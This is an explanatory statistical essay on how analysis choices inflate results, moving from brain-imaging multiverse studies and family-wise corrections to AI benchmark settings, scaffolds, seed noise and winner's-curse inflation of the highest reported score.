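For each of the nine hypotheses, at least four teams in this study found a significant effect. A researcher free to pick a pipeline for each hypothesis could therefore have reported nine positive findings. Each would have come from an analysis that an experienced laboratory had chosen in good faith, and each would have had a whole-brain correction. That correction accounts for the tens of thousands of voxels in one team's map, but not for the other 69 maps the researcher could have chosen from.

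Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues then looked for choices that predicted a yes answer. The strongest predictor was the smoothness of a team's final map, which ranged from 2.5 to 21 mm. Surprisingly, the smoothing width the team had applied was not a significant predictor. Some of the smoothness must have come from other steps, and Worsley's search over widths would have missed that part because it varies only the filter.

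The odds of a significant result were also 6.7 times as high for teams using FSL as for teams using SPM. Teams that corrected with formulas got significant results more often than teams that used permutation, which fits the inflated error rates in *Cluster failure*. But neither association held up consistently when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues resampled the data, and they advise caution because the analysis included only 64 teams. Starting from a standard, already cleaned version of the scans made no detectable difference.

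Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. On two hypotheses about gains, seven teams produced maps opposite to the majority's. Four of the seven had used models that didn't separate the response to larger gains from the response to doing the task at all.

### How much the maps agreed

A yes-or-no answer can make two similar analyses look contradictory. If the cut-off is 3.1 and one team's statistic is 3.0 while another's is 3.2, the teams report opposite findings from nearly identical evidence. The unthresholded maps that the NARPS teams submitted were much more alike than their answers. Within the largest group of similar teams, the average correlation between two maps ranged from 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. After thresholding, the active areas hardly overlapped.

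Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Go Figure*, arguing that brain images should also show results below the threshold, fading them out as the statistic gets weaker. They cite earlier work in which this display revealed more consistency in NARPS than people had recognised. In one of their own examples, a standard image from an attention task shows a single patch of activity on the right side of the brain, as though only that side responded. The faded version also shows a weaker response in the matching place on the left, which the threshold had hidden.

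This is a good reason not to read NARPS as proof that brain imaging produces arbitrary results, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same threshold and the same definition of each brain region to all the maps, the answers still varied about as much as before. In some places, the variation between maps was also several times what would be expected between separate datasets.

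The agreement between maps gives little protection against selective reporting either. Where most pipelines land close to the cut-off, a small change in one step can turn the answer from no to yes, and a researcher who tries a few pipelines will probably find one that gives a yes. The agreement does allow a less strict correction, as it does for neighbouring smoothing widths.

### PIMA: correcting across a list of specifications

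Multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, means running every reasonable analysis and reporting all the results. It shows readers how much the analysis choices matter, but leaves open what they should conclude if 6 analyses out of 20 are significant. Post-selection inference in multiverse analysis (PIMA), which Girardi and colleagues published in 2024, adds a family-wise correction. Vesely and Andreella summarise and extend PIMA in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026).

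Suppose a researcher asks whether people with more musical training respond more strongly to speech in one brain region. The analysis could adjust for age, hearing or both, drop outliers or keep them, and measure training in years or in hours. Each complete version of the statistical model is a specification. PIMA works through them as follows:

1. List all K specifications.
2. Fit each one as though training had no effect, and calculate each volunteer's score contribution, which measures how far that person's data point towards an effect. In ordinary linear regression, it is the unexplained part of the brain response multiplied by the part of the training that the other variables do not predict.
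3. Add up the contributions within each specification and divide by their standard deviation, which gives one statistic, T, per specification.
4. Flip the signs of a random set of volunteers' contributions, using the same volunteers in every specification. Recalculate all K statistics and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
5. Repeat step 4 several thousand times. The global p-value is the proportion of these maxima that are at least as large as the maximum in the real data.

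The sign flips work as they do for brain images, and flipping the signs for the same people in every specification preserves the overlap between specifications. With 20 specifications that give nearly identical results, T has to exceed about 1.96, the usual cut-off for a single two-sided test. If the 20 were unrelated, the cut-off would rise to about 3.0. PIMA uses the data to find the right cut-off between these values. The guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows.

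The global p-value supports only the claim that at least one specification shows an effect. Specification curve analysis, an older method, supports no more than that. PIMA also gives each specification its own adjusted p-value, which in the simplest version is the proportion of maxima that reach that specification's T. With these, the chance of even one false claim about any specification stays at 5%, including when some of the others show real effects. Vesely and Andreella stress that this property, called strong control, lets a researcher look at all the results and then "select and report a preferred specification". PIMA can also put a lower limit on how many specifications show an effect, much as all-resolutions inference does for voxels.

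PIMA treats observations as independent, which fails when the same person contributes several. Someone with a strong response on Monday will probably have one on Tuesday too, and flipping the two days separately would treat one person as two. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which describes how people differ from one another. Researchers can defensibly describe those differences in several ways, and a wrong choice can inflate the false-positive rate in every specification.

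Vesely and Andreella's extension, PIMAX, avoids the choice by working in two stages. It first fits a separate model to each person's data and keeps one summary number, such as the slope relating response to task difficulty. It then flips signs person by person and takes the maximum across specifications as before. People can differ in how variable they are and in how much data they contribute. However, the method needs a reasonably large number of people, and the summaries must be close to unbiased, which is doubtful when each person supplies only a few observations.

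### Combining pipelines instead of choosing one

PIMA needs each volunteer's contribution under every specification. The public archive lacks most of this information for the NARPS pipelines. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, note that it has maps for individual volunteers from only four of the 70 teams, and only group results from the rest. Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, offer a method that needs only the group maps. It merges the results of all the pipelines into one map, so it doesn't have to correct for selecting the best one.

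Ordinary meta-analysis combines separate studies. One standard formula, Stouffer's method, averages their Z-scores (statistics scaled so that noise has a standard deviation of 1) and multiplies by the square root of the number of studies, because independent studies reinforce one another. Twenty pipelines run on the same scans are not 20 studies. If every pair of K pipelines has correlation r, the noise in their average has variance

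(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

and the combined score should be the average divided by the square root of this. Take 20 pipelines with a correlation of 0.8 and an average Z of 1.5. Stouffer's method gives 6.7, which looks overwhelming. The corrected formula gives 1.67, short of the two-sided cut-off of 1.96.

Lefort-Besnard and colleagues tested several versions of this correction on simulated noise with 20 to 100 pipelines, and all of them kept the false-positive rate at each voxel close to 5%. On real data, however, their results differed. One version gives less weight to pipelines that closely resemble others, which in theory makes the best use of the information. On 55 NARPS maps for the first hypothesis, it marked 48% of the brain as significant, compared with 9% for the simple corrected average. Most of the extra area came from teams whose maps showed the opposite pattern to the rest, because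 this version gave their unusual maps more weight.

On a more uniform set of 24 pipelines, all the versions gave similar results, marking between 28% and 31% of the brain. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues recommend the simple average as the default. These percentages use a cut-off of 0.05 per voxel, with no correction for the number of voxels, so a family-wise claim about the whole brain would need that correction.

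The two approaches can disagree about the same results. Suppose 19 of the 20 pipelines give a Z of 1 and one gives 4. PIMA would report an effect in that one pipeline, since 4 exceeds even the strictest cut-off of about 3.0. The combined score would be 1.28, which is not significant. Now suppose all 20 give 1.9. None passes on its own, so PIMA reports nothing, but the combined score is 2.11 and passes. A researcher using PIMA can claim that a particular analysis shows an effect that searching the list does not explain. The combined map lets a researcher claim that the analyses together point to an effect, but not that any particular one does.

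### What belongs on the list

Both methods assume that every pipeline on the list is a sound way to answer the same question, and neither can detect one that isn't. The four NARPS teams that mixed up gains with general task activity had found a real signal, so a family-wise correction would not be expected to remove it. PIMA is more exposed to such errors than a simple average is, because a single faulty pipeline can supply the maximum, while four faulty maps in an average of 64 carry a sixteenth of the weight.

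The list also has to be complete, which is harder to achieve for pipelines than for smoothing widths. A researcher can cover every width between two limits, but the possible pipelines have no such limits. Germani and colleagues built the uniform set of 24 by crossing two software packages, two smoothing widths, three ways of handling head movement and two models of the blood-flow response. They describe it as a controlled but non-exhaustive part of the possibilities. A correction over those 24 would not cover a researcher who had also tried AFNI or a different rule for excluding volunteers. Even a well-informed list might omit many pipelines, since the 70 teams in NARPS, working independently, produced 70 different ones. In imaging, a reader can at least compare the declared list with common practice, whereas outsiders seldom know how many configurations an AI developer tried.

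## How AI evaluation settings are chosen and how far they move scores

Outsiders can measure how much a developer's choice of configuration could have changed a score, even without a list of the configurations the developer tried. Independent groups have rerun benchmarks under different settings. The effects range from undetectable, when changing the prompt on a simple multiple-choice test, to 80 percentage points, when changing the scaffold on a set of interactive games.

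### The choices behind one score

GPQA-Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks. Everyone uses the same 198 questions, each with four possible answers, but evaluators still have to write the prompt. Of the software libraries Epoch AI compared, one ends the prompt with "Let's think step by step", another asks only for the letter of the answer, and some add an opening message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. Evaluators can also include a few solved examples.

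The evaluator also chooses decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word. Besides temperature, the main one is top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable words. Models that reason before answering have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they write while thinking. The evaluator also has to cap the length of the output and decide whether to ask each question once, average several attempts, or count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds.

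Outside evaluators usually reach a model through an API provider, a company that hosts the model and answers requests over the internet. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. Every model's score varied between providers. Some providers cut answers short or rejected requests when traffic was heavy. Epoch AI counted these failures as wrong answers, which it does not normally do in its published results, so the test probably overstates the effect on a careful evaluation. A fault that was harder to spot kept the reasoning-effort setting from reaching one provider, so a model performed equally well at all three effort levels.

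On multiple-choice benchmarks, software finds the chosen letter in the model's reply and checks it against the key. Benchmarks with open-ended answers often use a second model as the grader. The evaluator also decides which items count. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70% on 477 problems would fall to 66.8% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

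Many evaluation settings, such as prompt and temperature, have little effect on GPQA-Diamond scores. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with one open model, gpt-oss, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain the spread, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. The scores that developers report on this benchmark also match independent runs. A developer could still gain a few points by publishing only its highest-scoring run, but the gain would come from chance rather than a better prompt.

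### Re-analysing answers, producing new ones and changing the model

An evaluator can change the grader, the extraction rule or the list of counted items without collecting new answers from the model. Changing the prompt, decoding settings, scaffold or compute budget requires new answers from the same model. The evaluator can also replace the model with a variant, such as one with looser safeguards or compressed weights.

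Only re-analysing the same answers closely resembles a search over smoothing widths. Worsley and colleagues smoothed one set of scans in 13 ways. An evaluator can likewise pass one set of answers through 13 graders, usually at modest cost, and see exactly how the results overlap.

Re-analysis can have a large effect on scores. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from the independent firm Vals AI, reports that the Anthropic model scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. When the model refused a task, Vals AI let two other Claude models step in. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score to 79.03%, which is 16 fewer passes out of 267. The choice of grader can matter even more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites evidence that on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, changing the grading model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points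 without changing the order of the systems. Such a shift doesn't distort a comparison that uses the same grader for every system, but it can create or hide a lead when the graders differ.

Smoothing a brain scan affects how clearly a researcher can see activity that has already happened. Changing the prompt or scaffold in an AI evaluation is more like giving the volunteers different instructions and scanning them again. A scaffold that lets a model keep notes, for example, changes what the system can do, so each configuration has its own true score, and the best-scoring one may really be better. The new answers also add random variation, and the evaluator pays for every run.

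Scores also depend on which variant of a model is tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has more safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos. Developers can train many variants and release one, as Meta did after privately testing 27 on a public leaderboard.

An evaluator cannot always tell when a model variant has changed. A provider that compresses a model's weights to save memory has changed the variant, but may not tell the evaluator.

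### Seeds, temperature and hardware

Scores on small mathematics benchmarks can vary widely when only the random seed changes. The seed is the number that starts the sequence of random word choices. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the seed. On AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems worth 3.3 percentage points each, scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds. On AMC'23, which has 40 problems, they varied by up to 13 points.

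Hochlehnert and colleagues then varied other settings, in most tests averaging over ten seeds on the two small benchmarks. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed a model's average score by up to 15 points, and varying top-p changed it by up to 8. They also ran identical configurations on five clusters with different graphics processors, and one model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between clusters.

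Noise accounts for part of these figures. Repeated runs of that model family on AIME'24 have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so an average of ten runs still has a standard error of nearly 2. Among five such averages, the highest would typically exceed the lowest by about 4 points even if the hardware made no difference. The headline figures are also the largest effects across several models and benchmarks, so the "up to 8 points" that Hochlehnert and colleagues observed is not the usual effect of changing a graphics card.

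Differences between two evaluation libraries were smaller. One model scored 26.6% in both, while another scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other, or about 20 correct answers versus 16 across three runs of 30 problems. Prompt format mattered more for models trained to follow instructions. They lost accuracy when the evaluator left out the chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends. A tight limit on output length also lowered scores by cutting off the reasoning before the model reached an answer.

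These effects can be as large as some published improvements. The Open-RS models are versions of a small DeepSeek model trained further with reinforcement learning, with reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran everything on one standard setup, the original model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the differences was significant. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, reached 37.0%, a robust improvement. The original Open-RS scores could have been higher because of lucky seeds, different settings or deliberate selection, and the failed replication does not show which.

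For fair comparisons, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping those values across tasks. This prevents a model from losing because it ran at an unsuitable temperature. It also means that every published score comes from a search over settings, so evaluators need to report how many settings they tried.

### Settings that reverse a ranking

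If a change of settings moved every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested whether rankings change with settings, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and five benchmarks that cover truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and needless refusals. The study combined four prompts, three decoding settings, three numbers of solved examples and two scoring methods, leaving out impossible combinations. All three models could be compared on 48 configurations for each of four benchmarks and on 12 for the fifth.

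On every benchmark, the choice of configuration changed the order of at least one pair of models. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, an evaluator could obtain any of the six possible rankings of the three models. In the least stable pair on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark, one model led in most of the 48 configurations, but the other led in 23.

The scoring method contributed to this instability. In one method, the model writes an answer and software extracts the choice. In the other, the model writes nothing and software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. The two methods measure different things, so switching between them is not re-analysis of the same answers. When Li and colleagues used only written answers, the minority on TruthfulQA fell to 13 of 36 configurations. The ranking was the same in all 12 configurations that used probabilities.

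Li and colleagues ran one model through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally identical settings. Its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on the bias benchmark BBQ because the packages scored different candidate answers under the same benchmark name.

The reversals are weaker evidence about pairs of models that are far apart in ability. Li and colleagues counted every reversal, however small the difference in scores, and two models of similar ability will often swap places on a benchmark of about 295 items. They used compressed versions of small, older models and did not test whether individual reversals were statistically significant. They list family-wise correction as future work for anyone who wants to draw statistical inferences from the most extreme results.

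### Scaffolds on agent benchmarks

The largest measured effects come from changing the scaffold on agent benchmarks, which require a model to act rather than just answer questions. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. The benchmark's standard scaffold is deliberately plain so that every developer's model faces the same conditions.

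In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

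ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's next model both ways on games it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the result for every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
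| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the standard scaffold to OpenAI's added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the standard scaffold but hardly affected them with OpenAI's, so a developer who measured the effect of effort under one scaffold could not assume it would be the same under the other. At maximum effort, the run with OpenAI's scaffold also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

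A good scaffold may help rival models just as much. Strands Agents, which makes open-source agent software, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands scaffold, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's figure for its own product and may come from a different set of games, so it does not establish that Opus 5 equals Astra. Still, it makes the leaderboard gap a poor guide to how the two models would compare with equally good scaffolds.

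Settings have smaller but still substantial effects on other benchmarks. In BenchCAD, a model writes code to reproduce a mechanical part from pictures and is scored on how closely its shape overlaps the original. Fable 5.1 scored 0.437 without tools and 0.843 when Anthropic let it run code and crop images. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about a large collection of US Treasury documents. Anthropic's previous model scored 67.1% when it received the documents as text. Databricks, which created the benchmark, supplied them as images and got 57.9% from the version of that model with more safeguards.

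When evaluators share a scaffold, their results can agree closely. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic and the public leaderboard both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5, and the leaderboard lists 51.8%. For Fable 5, the figures are 42.0% and 44.5%, a difference that the standard errors can explain.

### Names for misleading habits

Critics of machine-learning evaluation use the term "questionable research practices" for conduct that can distort a result without amounting to fraud. "Hacking" means choosing a setting after seeing the results and reporting only the favourable one. Evaluators can do this with prompts (prompt hacking), scaffolds or evaluation software (harness hacking), or decoding settings (runtime hacking). In subset hacking, they drop items until the preferred model wins. "Nerfing" means disadvantaging the comparator, for example by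 spending less effort on its prompt.

These labels can describe what may have gone wrong with a particular score. They come from a list of possible problems that was not meant to measure how common those problems are. Evidence that a benchmark is sensitive to its settings doesn't show how common they are either, because a developer may have had good reasons for the settings it chose and never tried any others.

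### What launch reports disclose

Developers' reports give details about evaluation settings that their headline scores leave out. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic ran its models at maximum reasoning effort with default decoding settings and averaged five trials, unless it states otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch report for that model, states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so the selection is documented. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI published the 99.9% score from high effort rather than the 98.6% from maximum effort.

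Anthropic also departs from its default on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark. It reports Fable 5.1's score at medium effort, where it peaks, and the older Fable 5's score at extra-high effort. A chart shows the results at other effort levels, so readers can compare the chosen settings with the alternatives.

Developers seldom evaluate competitors' models in the same way as their own. Anthropic took competitors' scores from their developers' reports or from public leaderboards. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash describes a similar practice, using competitors' self-reported scores by default. Using published scores saves money and lets each model benefit from its own developer's tuning, but it mixes prompts, scaffolds and graders within one table.

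The clearest example is the ARC-AGI-3 row in OpenAI's launch table, which lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's own scaffold, which changes two settings, but does not mention that Sol's score came from the standard one. With the standard scaffold, Astra's best score was 62.7%, still far ahead of the other two models. Buntz (2026), reporting the launch for the trade magazine *R&D World*, gave both of Astra's scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the different scaffolds.

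We can only infer whether OpenAI chose that scaffold because it produced a high score. The company investigated the settings after seeing Sol's poor result, which fits the pattern of harness hacking. But it published them weeks before Astra's launch, and they match the settings in its own products, which is a good reason to use them. The comparison is misleading because it puts the older score beside the new one.

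Anthropic and OpenAI made different choices about whether to add instructions to the prompt on FrontierCode, a benchmark that fails any solution that edits files outside the task, even if the edits are helpful. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced such edits by Fable 5.1, but it reported scores from the official evaluation without the instruction. OpenAI ran Astra with an added message that told it to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity. OpenAI disclosed the full text, which resembles an instruction in its Codex product, and said it had not optimised the prompt for the benchmark. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version, against 63.6% for Fable 5.1 and 64.9% for Fable 5. The added message could easily account for Astra's 0.9-point lead over Fable 5.1, but nobody has published the runs needed to determine whether it does.

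Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a desktop computer, OpenAI lists 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Opus 5 on the tasks that work offline. Anthropic lists 75.4% for Opus 5 and 77.9% for Fable 5.1, after correcting some task files and grading scripts. Because the tests differed, these scores don't establish that Fable 5.1 is ahead of Astra. On the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional, Anthropic reports 62.1% for Fable 5.1, but OpenAI got 58.1% when it evaluated the model itself. Astra's score of 63.4% is 1.3 points above Anthropic's figure and 5.3 points above OpenAI's.

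Limits on running time or the number of steps can also lower a comparison model's score. In OpenAI's test of recent browser vulnerabilities, the table lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. A footnote attributes Sol's low score to a 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits. Astra scores much higher either way, but the ratio of their scores falls from about 7 to about 3.4.

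Not every choice favours the developer's own model. OpenAI's table shows Astra scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, below Fable 5.1's 65.0%. For a safety test of computer use, OpenAI ran its own and Anthropic's models with the same generic scaffold and without the extra protections in its products. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 zero on OSWorld tasks where its safeguards intervened, which probably lowered its score.

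These reports document the final settings fairly well but the alternatives only in places. ARC Prize's 12 results cover every combination of two scaffolds and six effort levels, so readers can see which results OpenAI's 99.9% was chosen from. Readers know about the brevity instruction that Anthropic did not use only because the company mentioned it, and a statement that a prompt "was not optimized" does not give the number of prompts tried.

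## How much reporting the highest score inflates it

The winner's curse inflates the highest score even when all the configurations are equally good, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out for prompts. The size of the inflation depends on the number of configurations, the noise in each score, and how much of that noise the configurations share.

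### Twenty equally good configurations

Let μ be the true score of every configuration, σ the standard deviation of the noise in each observed score, and ρ the correlation between the noise in any two scores. If ρ is zero or positive and the noise follows a bell curve, each score can be split into three parts:

score of configuration i = μ + σ√ρ × C + σ√(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ

C and all the Eᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. C is the luck shared by all configurations, such as drawing an easy set of items, and Eᵢ is the luck specific to configuration i.

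The configuration with the highest score is simply the one with the highest Eᵢ, because the other two parts are the same for all of them. Shared luck is as likely to be bad as good, so it averages out to zero. That leaves

expected inflation = σ√(1 − ρ) × m_K

where m_K is the expected value of the largest of K standard normal draws:

| Configurations tried (K) | m_K |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
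| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

These values rise slowly as the number of configurations grows. Trying 50 configurations instead of 20 increases the inflation by only a fifth, so even a rough idea of the number of attempts gives a usable estimate.

The noise depends mainly on the number of items. If the true accuracy is 70% and the benchmark has N items, σ is √(0.7 × 0.3 / N). That is 2.05 percentage points for 500 items and 8.4 points for 30. With 20 configurations, the expected inflation in points is:

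| Items | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (the size of AIME'24) | 15.6 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| 198 (GPQA-Diamond) | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

On 30 items, the expected published score of a model with a true accuracy of 70% could therefore be between 77% and 86%. The bell-curve approximation slightly overstates the inflation on so few items, partly because no score can exceed 100%. An exact calculation for 20 independent configurations gives an inflation of 14.8 points instead of 15.6. If the developer runs the comparator only once, the comparator's score has no such inflation, and the full amount is added to the margin between the two models.

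### Testing the formula on real configurations

*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) measured this inflation for eight configurations of one open model with 7 billion parameters. The configurations combined two temperatures, prompts with and without solved examples, and answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers tested each configuration on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and treated its accuracy on all 4,000 as its true score. They then drew small random sets of questions 20,000 times and recorded which configuration scored highest each time.

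When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the largest of the eight errors averaged 5.15 points. The errors had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the formula above gives a ρ of about 0.64. When each configuration had its own eight questions, ρ was zero and the formula predicts 24.2 points, close to the measured 24.1. Both designs use 64 questions in total, so a developer who wants to limit inflation should give every configuration the same questions.

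The formula works less well when a test has few items and scores are close to 100%. In eight-item tests of small image and medical classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate, a bell-curve model predicted that the best score would be 7.6 to 7.9 points too high. It was actually 2.1 to 2.4 points too high.

Viakhirev and colleagues also proved an upper limit that does not assume the noise follows a bell curve. If no two configurations have negatively correlated noise and all have the same σ, the expected inflation cannot exceed σ(K − 1)/√K. For 20 configurations and 500 items at 70% accuracy, the limit is 8.7 points. That is more than twice the bell-curve figure even at ρ = 0, so the limit is too loose to use as an estimate.

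### When some configurations really are better

The inflation was smaller because the eight configurations were not equally good. On 64 shared questions, the winner scored 3.5 points above its true score, whereas equally good configurations would have produced a gap of 5.15 points. A worse configuration needs more luck to win, so the one with the largest upward error often loses.

A simple model shows how the winner's lead divides into skill and luck. Suppose the true scores also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, and write s for the unshared noise σ√(1 − ρ). Observed scores then have a spread of √(τ² + s²) around their shared average, and the winner's expected lead over that average is m_K times this spread. The real share of the lead is τ²/(τ² + s²), and the rest is inflation. With 20 configurations, 500 items, 70% average accuracy and ρ = 0.8, s is 0.9 points, which gives:

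| Spread of true scores (τ, points) | Winner's observed lead over the average | Real part | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 0.4 |

Half of the lead is real when the true scores vary as much as the noise does, and 95% is real when they vary about four times as much.

Smith and Winkler (2007) found, in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, that the inflation shrinks fairly slowly as the gaps between the options' true values grow. They considered a choice between three options whose estimated values each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. With a gap of 1 between each option and the next, the excess is still 0.54, although the chooser picks the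 best option 73% of the time. The excess falls to 0.21 for a gap of 2 and 0.07 for a gap of 3. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of a simulation error, which made the problem look much smaller for options that differ moderately.

The same developer can therefore have a real gain on one benchmark and a lucky one on another. Almost all of Astra's gain from OpenAI's scaffold on ARC-AGI-3 is real, because noise could not produce a difference that large. But luck probably explains much of the lead that the best of Epoch AI's setups for gpt-oss had on GPQA-Diamond.

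### Which randomness counts

Scores vary because of prediction noise and data noise, as Wang (2025) calls them in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Prediction noise comes from the model, which can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Data noise comes from the benchmark, whose makers could have written many other sets of questions.

Prediction noise inflates the highest score whatever the score is meant to measure. Even if the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified are the only ones that matter, luck in one run on them does not carry over to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran that benchmark ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. The best run of each combination beat its worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points, although nothing changed between runs. One combination, which used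 the open model Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold, averaged 23.9% and reached 26.4% in its best run, so reporting that run alone would have overstated the system's average score by 2.5 points. The formula predicts 2.2 points, using the measured standard deviation of 1.4 points and m₁₀ = 1.54.

Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most probable next word, did not remove this variation. The software that runs a model causes tiny rounding differences by processing requests in batches and in parallel. Repeated runs of the same task usually diverged early, often within the first few per cent of the text, and then took different approaches.

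Data noise matters only if the score is meant to apply to other items. Suppose one prompt gets 352 of the 500 items right on every run and another gets 348. If those 500 items are the whole target, the first prompt is better by 0.8 points, and the difference needs no correction. Wang compares this to a driving test whose questions are published in advance. If the 500 items represent software repair in general, the first prompt may have led only because four more of them happened to suit it, and a new set could reverse the order.

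Most benchmarks are meant to measure a wider ability, so both prediction noise and data noise matter. Rerunning the same items measures only prediction noise, so a developer who gets almost the same score in five runs still doesn't know how large the data noise is. Lowering the temperature may not reduce the total noise on new items. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

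Wang also measured the size of each kind of noise, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, most of the data noise cancels out because hard questions are hard for both, and the prediction noise is usually larger than what remains. In the model of question difficulty that fits Wang's results, prediction noise makes up half the variance of a score from a single run. This limits ρ to about 0.5 even for two runs of an identical configuration, since each run has its own prediction noise. Reporting the highest of 20 such runs at 70% accuracy on 500 items would inflate the score by 2.7 points, the middle figure in the earlier table. Anthropic's practice of averaging five trials would cut that to about 1.2 points if the developer applied it to all 20 candidates before choosing.

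Wang's model gives a rough guide. For Qwen3-32B, it predicts a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.35 points, close to the 1.4 that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. For Devstral-2, a stronger language model, it predicts 1.5 points with their simple scaffold, but they measured 1.1. Scores on small benchmarks vary much more between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results from three runs of each model on each benchmark. Almost 90% of the standard deviations were below 1 point, but they reached 4.2 on a benchmark with 100 questions.

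### The same effect on public leaderboards

A leaderboard also selects the highest of many noisy scores, and its results are public, which makes the inflation easier to estimate. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did this for SWE-bench Verified. Their snapshot, from early 2026, has 173 entries, each a model with its scaffold, and records which of the 500 tasks each one solved. Their method is a version of the bootstrap, a standard technique that estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data:

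1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
2. Rank all 173 entries by their results on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the leader's score on the drawn tasks and subtract the same entry's score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

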